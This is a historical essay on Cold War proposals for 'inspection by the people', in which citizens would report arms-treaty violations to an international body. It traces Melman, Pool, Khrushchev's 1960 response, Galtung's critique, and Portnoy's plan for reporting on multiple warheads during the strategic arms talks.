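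Feld had a practical reason for wanting such techniques. Apparently reliable sources had estimated that the Soviet Union could hide nuclear material from its existing stocks with little risk of later discovery, and their figures ranged from enough for about 50 large thermonuclear bombs to enough for about 500. Feld thought that inspectors with free access to the nuclear plants could narrow the uncertainty by combining records of power production, mining and ore processing. But to use any material they missed, a government would have to turn it into weapons, deploy them and keep them ready, and he thought that psychological inspection and inspection by the people might be most useful at this stage.

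He was probably right about bombs that a government meant to use soon, because missile crews, mechanics and guards would all have to know something. The argument is weaker for a reserve of bombs in a vault, which a handful of people could look after for years, needing a larger group only once a crisis had begun.

Feld suggested another non-physical method, which Melman had not developed: an international intelligence network. He thought any comprehensive control system would probably need one, although nobody had experience using one to detect violations of an international agreement. Such a network could have sought out informants instead of waiting for them to write. Governments would presumably have disliked it even more than a public address for letters, since its agents would have been spies in the ordinary sense.

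Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn endorsed the duty to report in the 1960 edition of *World Peace Through World Law*. The next year, Szilard published the most detailed plan for making it work.

### A population united behind its government

In his *Daedalus* essay on public opinion and propaganda, Pool discussed psychological inspection, a term he credited to Lewis Bohn. He granted the main objection to it, that no inspection scheme is likely to succeed against a population united in hostility to the inspectors and determined to protect its government. He compared the problem to guerrilla warfare, in which an army cannot suppress even a small band that the local people are willing to hide.

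But guerrillas also depend on that support, and Pool based his reply on this. He argued that a government preparing to cheat on a large scale must involve many people, and that still more will notice something unusual. Not all of them need to side with the inspectors, because anything that makes even a few more likely to do so makes cheating harder and riskier.

Pool thought the best way to divide a population from a cheating government was to have the government itself tell people that they had a duty to cooperate with inspectors. Under an agreement, Khrushchev or his successor would periodically lecture the Soviet people on this duty, and Soviet law and Communist Party resolutions would repeat the message. If the leaders then ordered a secret missile program, they would have to rely on officials and technicians who had heard for years that such work was wrong, and some of them would not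 realize that the speeches were only for show.

Pool admitted that this picture was fantastic in 1960, but thought smaller steps in the same direction would also help. To show how propaganda can commit a government, he described the American exhibition in Moscow, which displayed the consumer goods that Americans could buy. Soviet propagandists answered that their own citizens had the same things and opened a rival display of cars, television sets and housing at the entrance, which encouraged the public to want more of them. Pool expected campaigning for disarmament to have a similar effect. Soviet leaders could hardly promote it around the world without making it popular at home, and the more they praised it, the harder they would find it to explain why inspectors were unwelcome.

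This is a better answer to the example of Palestine than anything in Melman's report. The Haganah's leaders had never told their supporters to help British searchers, whereas a disarmament treaty would begin with a public promise by the government itself. Portnoy cited a 1968 study by R. D. Burns of arms agreements between the world wars that supports this distinction. Burns found more violations of the treaties with elaborate inspection than of those without it, but he attributed this to countries breaking terms that others had imposed on them, as at Versailles, while mostly keeping terms they had negotiated freely.

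Pool's own essay gives a reason for doubt. He noted that Soviet leaders could publicly promise never to strike first while their military doctrine, kept fairly quiet, justified a pre-emptive strike. If officers could accept that contradiction, missile engineers could probably accept a similar one. Pool thought such promises would still have some restraining effect, since a few people at key points might misunderstand or disobey their orders. A few such people would be enough for an inspectorate that needs one good informant, but a government deciding whether to disarm would find it hard to know how much to rely on them.

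### Closed societies and Khrushchev's answer

According to Portnoy, the most persistent criticism of the idea was that it was politically unacceptable, especially in a closed society like the Soviet Union. He cited Alexander Dallin's *The Soviet Union and Disarmament* (1964) and James Dougherty's *Arms Control and Disarmament* (1966) as examples. Dallin also raised the concern that informants would fear their own government.

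Pool had argued almost the reverse, that unless the state used vigorous terror, Soviet citizens were at least as likely as people in a free country to cooperate with foreign inspectors. He thought constant propaganda for loyalty had helped to alienate many of them from their rulers. He described Russians who slipped unsigned notes to foreign visitors, or who criticized the government freely until a third person came near. They called the government "they", not "we". In his view, such people could expose their rulers without feeling that they had betrayed the country they loved. The authorities could keep inspectors away from the public, but only by measures that would show once more that they did not trust their own people.

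The unsigned notes are evidence that some Soviet citizens wanted to tell foreigners things. They are weaker evidence about weapons workers, who had more to lose than people who met tourists and whom the police watched more closely. The argument also depends on Pool's condition that there be no vigorous terror. A government that had decided to risk nuclear war by cheating would probably be willing to frighten its engineers. Pool expected the Kremlin to reject free contact at first and to keep treating the search for information as espionage.

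The closest thing to an official Soviet response was a promise Khrushchev made in New York on 26 September 1960, at a lunch the Canadian-born industrialist Cyrus Eaton gave for him and a group of American and Canadian guests. Portnoy quoted the promise from the *New York Times*. A fuller version appears in *On Peaceful Co-existence* (1961), an English-language collection published in Moscow under the older spelling "Khrushchov". In that version the questioner is a Dr. Hill, who pointed out that both countries were so large that violations might take place in remote regions, and asked how Khrushchev would react to the idea of the population reporting suspected violations to an international agency.

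According to the Moscow text, Khrushchev solemnly declared that his government welcomed "all that Dr. Hill" had said, and that he could put his name to it. The *New York Times* reported that he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time, but the Moscow text does not include those last words. More importantly, Hill had begun by praising the Soviet plan for general and complete disarmament, so Khrushchev was partly welcoming support for himself. Neither version mentions Melman.

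Khrushchev made the limits of the promise clearer in his speech at the same lunch. He wanted countries to agree on complete disarmament before he would discuss control. The Soviet Union, he said, demanded "controlled disarmament, and not control over armaments". On that view, citizens might report a hidden bomb once every country had agreed to give up its weapons, but they would have no role in a treaty that only limited missiles. Three days earlier, at the United Nations, he had condemned American reconnaissance flights over Soviet territory as aggression.

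The exchange fits Pool's theory that public competition can push a government into commitments it would not otherwise make. Khrushchev could hardly say no when asked in front of foreign guests whether he trusted his own people to help enforce peace. But under Pool's theory he also had to keep repeating the answer at home until officials believed it, so one reply at a lunch in New York was not enough.

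### A line in a survey, and the research money

By November 1962 non-physical inspection had become a standard entry in lists of inspection methods. Finkelstein, then vice-president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave it a sentence in his survey of inspection techniques. He described "psychological" or human inspection as a way of getting information from the population of the inspected country, thought it relevant to every kind of arms restriction, and referred readers to Melman's book and Bohn's writing. He neither recommended nor criticized the method there.

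Finkelstein's account of what inspection is for helps explain why governments might have found inspection by the people unattractive. He thought inspection should deter violations, detect those that happen anyway, and reassure each party that the others are keeping their word. Informants might do the first two fairly well, but they are much less useful for the third. An inspector who visits every declared missile factory and finds it idle gives the other side some evidence of compliance. But if a year passes with no letter from the Soviet Union, there may be no violation to report, or people may be too frightened to report it. Finkelstein expected reassurance to matter greatly to domestic audiences such as the US Congress, which would have been hard to persuade with a mere absence of reports.

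The US government spent its research money accordingly. Finkelstein reported that the largest American investment in arms-control research was Project Vela, the Defense Department's effort to improve the detection of nuclear tests, which had a budget of $60 million in a single year. That was about 600 times the government's annual spending on lie-detection research at the time. Seismographs and satellites cost more than interviews, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but even the program Orlansky recommended would have cost less than one percent of Vela's budget.

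Two official reports dealt with related subjects, but neither was an official trial of Melman's scheme. Orlansky's report for the Pentagon was mainly about whether the polygraph worked, and Fisher's report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was mainly about penalties for treaty violators.

Officials also had the easier option of prohibiting only what they could observe from outside a country, which left them little need for help from anyone inside it. Finkelstein described an American and British offer to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water without special inspection. The offer left out underground tests because instruments could not always identify them. The 1963 treaty took this form.

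### Galtung and the lawyers

Galtung, who had surveyed Norwegians about popular inspection in 1964, offered a different explanation for the neglect of such ideas. In *Two Approaches To Disarmament* (1967), he argued that negotiators were copying their own countries' criminal law. They wanted a treaty to serve as the law, a detection system to find offenders, a tribunal to judge them, penalties, and something like a supreme court above it all. He thought this approach, which he called legalist, would probably never produce disarmament, because a distrustful lawyer can always find another loophole in the controls. He also thought that many controls might even create the cheating they were meant to prevent.

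He listed the things that negotiators overlooked because they did not fit this pattern: inspection of governments by their own people, rewards for countries that kept the treaty, tacit agreements, unilateral steps, and the presence of people other than lawyers at the negotiations. He thought the legalists on both sides understood one another only too well and so disregarded the same possibilities.

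One of Galtung's criticisms of sanctions in general matters a good deal for informants. He thought that penalties were almost certain to do harm if they treated a whole nation as guilty. Under such a system, an engineer who reported a secret missile plant might bring an embargo on his own family and neighbors, most of whom knew nothing about it, so a decent person would have a strong reason to keep quiet. Galtung suggested that any punishment should fall on the individuals responsible. An engineer could then feel that he was reporting a general without harming his country, which is much closer to what Melman and Szilard hoped people would feel.

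Burns's finding that closely inspected treaties had more violations does not confirm Galtung's suspicion of controls. The victors in 1919 imposed strict inspection because they expected Germany to cheat, so the finding cannot establish that inspection caused the cheating. Galtung's explanation of why negotiators ignored popular inspection is also hard to test, because Soviet secrecy and American espionage laws would have been enough to keep the idea out of negotiations even if the diplomats had been trained in sociology.

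According to Portnoy, Galtung's own paper on popular inspection set out conditions for success similar to Portnoy's four and acknowledged the danger of false reports.

### Mistaken reports, planted reports and repeated crises

Bohn had worried about both false and ambiguous reports. Many false letters would waste the inspectors' time and make them less alert, while even one ambiguous letter could do damage if a government took it seriously. Portnoy doubted that a treaty would survive many such alarms.

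Seismographs, like informants, could produce ambiguous evidence. Finkelstein quoted James Barrington, the Burmese delegate at the Geneva disarmament conference, as saying in 1962 that the instruments "do not get up and speak". They produce records that experts must interpret, and the experts of two rival countries may well disagree. Barrington wanted an impartial scientific body that could settle such disputes and, if necessary, inspect the site. Any system of inspection would need some procedure of this kind, so the question about informants is whether their reports would be so numerous or so unclear that the procedure would break down.

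By his own account, Portnoy was the first to propose one for them. He modeled it on the European Commission of Human Rights, which handled complaints from individuals in three steps. It first decided from its own information whether to accept a complaint. If it did, it put the evidence to the accused government, heard the reply, held an inquiry if necessary and tried to reach a settlement. The third step, sanctions, came only if everything else had failed.

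Governments had to answer only about a dozen complaints a year because the Commission had dismissed about 95 percent of its roughly 4,600 applications at the first step.

In Portnoy's version for arms control, the rival power would check each report against its own intelligence and decide whether to pursue it. He hoped that most reports would go no further. In a serious case, the accused government would see the report and have to explain itself, with documents if it had them and with an on-site inspection if nothing else settled the matter. A government that could not clear itself and would not correct the violation would face sanctions.

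The Commission's success depended on receiving few complaints, about 270 a year on average, as well as on rejecting many of them. An inspectorate that advertised on the radio in every country might receive 20,000 a year. If it dismissed 95 percent of them, 1,000 would remain, and the rival governments would confront one another about twenty times a week. A country could wreck the treaty by mailing in complaints, at no more than the cost of postage.

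A deeper difficulty is that the rival power would have struggled to check the informants' reports. Informants were supposed to report on research and production inside ordinary buildings, where satellites could not see. If a letter truthfully described a workshop making gyroscopes, the rival's photographs would probably show only a roof, leaving the rival unable to tell the letter from a false one.

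The effect can be large. Ten people might write separately about the same workshop to reviewers who cannot tell true letters from false ones and dismiss 95 percent of all letters. The chance that the reviewers keep at least one of the ten is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. If they can recognize even half of the true letters, the chance is more than 99.9 percent. These figures assume that the reviewers judge each letter on its own. Sensible reviewers would notice that ten letters named the same building, which would help them unless someone had planted all ten.

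Critics might also object to giving the job to an adversary, because reports would sometimes contain lawful military secrets and the rival would be both accuser and judge. Portnoy answered that countries that had freely signed a treaty would want it to last, so the accused would want to satisfy the accuser, and the accuser would not make unreasonable demands. He then conceded that international politics does not regularly follow such logic. One government might sincerely believe that only a visit could settle a report, while the other sincerely believed that the visitors were coming to spy.

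He concluded that governments should at first use inspection by the people only to supplement conventional methods, and should rely on it more as they gained experience of handling reports together. This would reduce the danger of constant crises, because nobody would have to treat an informant's letter as decisive. But informants would have the least influence over the outcome in the early years, when they would probably be taking the greatest risk.

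### Portnoy's test case

Portnoy wanted the two superpowers to try the idea immediately in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had begun in 1969. He proposed applying it to multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, which let one missile attack several targets. The United States had recently begun to deploy such missiles on land and planned to put them on submarines in January 1971. The Soviet Union was still testing its own. Portnoy feared that MIRVs would increase each side's striking power so much that a successful surprise attack would seem possible.

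He saw that physical inspection was almost useless for detecting multiple warheads. A satellite photograph cannot show whether a missile has one warhead or several, and an inspector on the ground could not tell from more than a few feet away. A government could also change the warheads before a visit, so inspectors would have to arrive by surprise and go wherever they liked. But the people who install the warheads know how many there are.

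Under his plan, newspapers in both countries would print the agreement from time to time, and a small joint committee would publicize it. Each government would test the other's mail by posting letters inside that country. Staff borrowed from the United Nations would receive and sort the reports. Each government would compare the reports about the other with its own intelligence, and could raise anything serious at the talks.

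Portnoy's scheme is much weaker than Melman's. It has no inspectorate with unrestricted access and no promise to protect informants, and a letter that passes the sorting leads only to an agenda item at a meeting. Portnoy made it weak deliberately because he wanted something governments might accept. He relied mainly on a test ban, which each side could monitor from a distance, to keep the Soviet Union from perfecting its warheads, and on the openness of American society to reveal any American violation. Reports from the public would add the extra confidence he thought both sides needed before they would sign.

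William Rogers, the US Secretary of State, had already said in 1969 that he doubted even the test ban could happen, because neither country knew how far the other had got. If the Americans pressed for a ban too eagerly, he explained, the Soviets would suspect them of having finished their own tests. A mailbox for informants would not have removed that suspicion. The agreement the two countries signed in 1972 did not limit multiple warheads, and it left each side to verify the limits it did set with its own satellites and other technical means.

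### Was the idea ignored?

Portnoy wrote that inspection by the people had caused "a considerable stir" when it first appeared, but that "politicians and academicians alike" had since ignored it almost completely. The claim about a stir is fair, though the audience was small. Between 1958 and 1962 the idea appeared in Slick's and Szilard's books, in Clark and Sohn's plan for world law, in *Dædalus*, and in Finkelstein's survey. Many of these writers knew one another, and nearly all were American.

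As evidence for the second half, Portnoy cited David Wainhouse's *Arms Control Agreements* (1968). Wainhouse had tried to examine every method of verification discussed in disarmament negotiations since the Second World War, and according to Portnoy the book contains no hint of inspection by the people. This is good evidence that no government seriously proposed the method in negotiations, since a survey of that kind should have mentioned it. Khrushchev's promise to Dr. Hill does not contradict this, because he made it at a lunch.

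But Wainhouse was surveying what diplomats had discussed, so his book reveals little about scholars. Portnoy's own footnotes show that scholars were still writing about the subject after the first few years. In 1963 Bowen wrote about questioning Soviet scientists, Dallin and Dougherty criticized the idea in 1964 and 1966, and Galtung published a survey about it in 1967. None of these works seems to have started a sustained debate, and Portnoy cited nothing later specifically about the method. "Almost completely ignored" is therefore accurate for governments but too strong for academics, who kept returning to the idea without building on one another's work.

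By 1970, the usual categories of verification left out inspection by the people. Portnoy quoted a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article in which Scoville divided verification into what a country could do from outside and on-site inspection by foreigners. This division omitted Feld's third kind, which relied on people, so someone who learned the field through Scoville's two categories could miss that citizen inspection had ever been proposed.

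### Later citations

Later writers still drew on the 1958 studies. A Canadian compendium of verification proposals included a version of Melman's scheme in 1982, and Bansak quoted him on hidden stockpiles thirty years later. Rotblat revived the proposals most fully, under the name "societal verification". Seven of the twelve references in his 1992 article are to Bohn, Evan, Szilard, Clark and Sohn, or Portnoy, and two of those seven are cited as appearing in Melman's book. Every work on the method that he cited there dated from 1971 or earlier.
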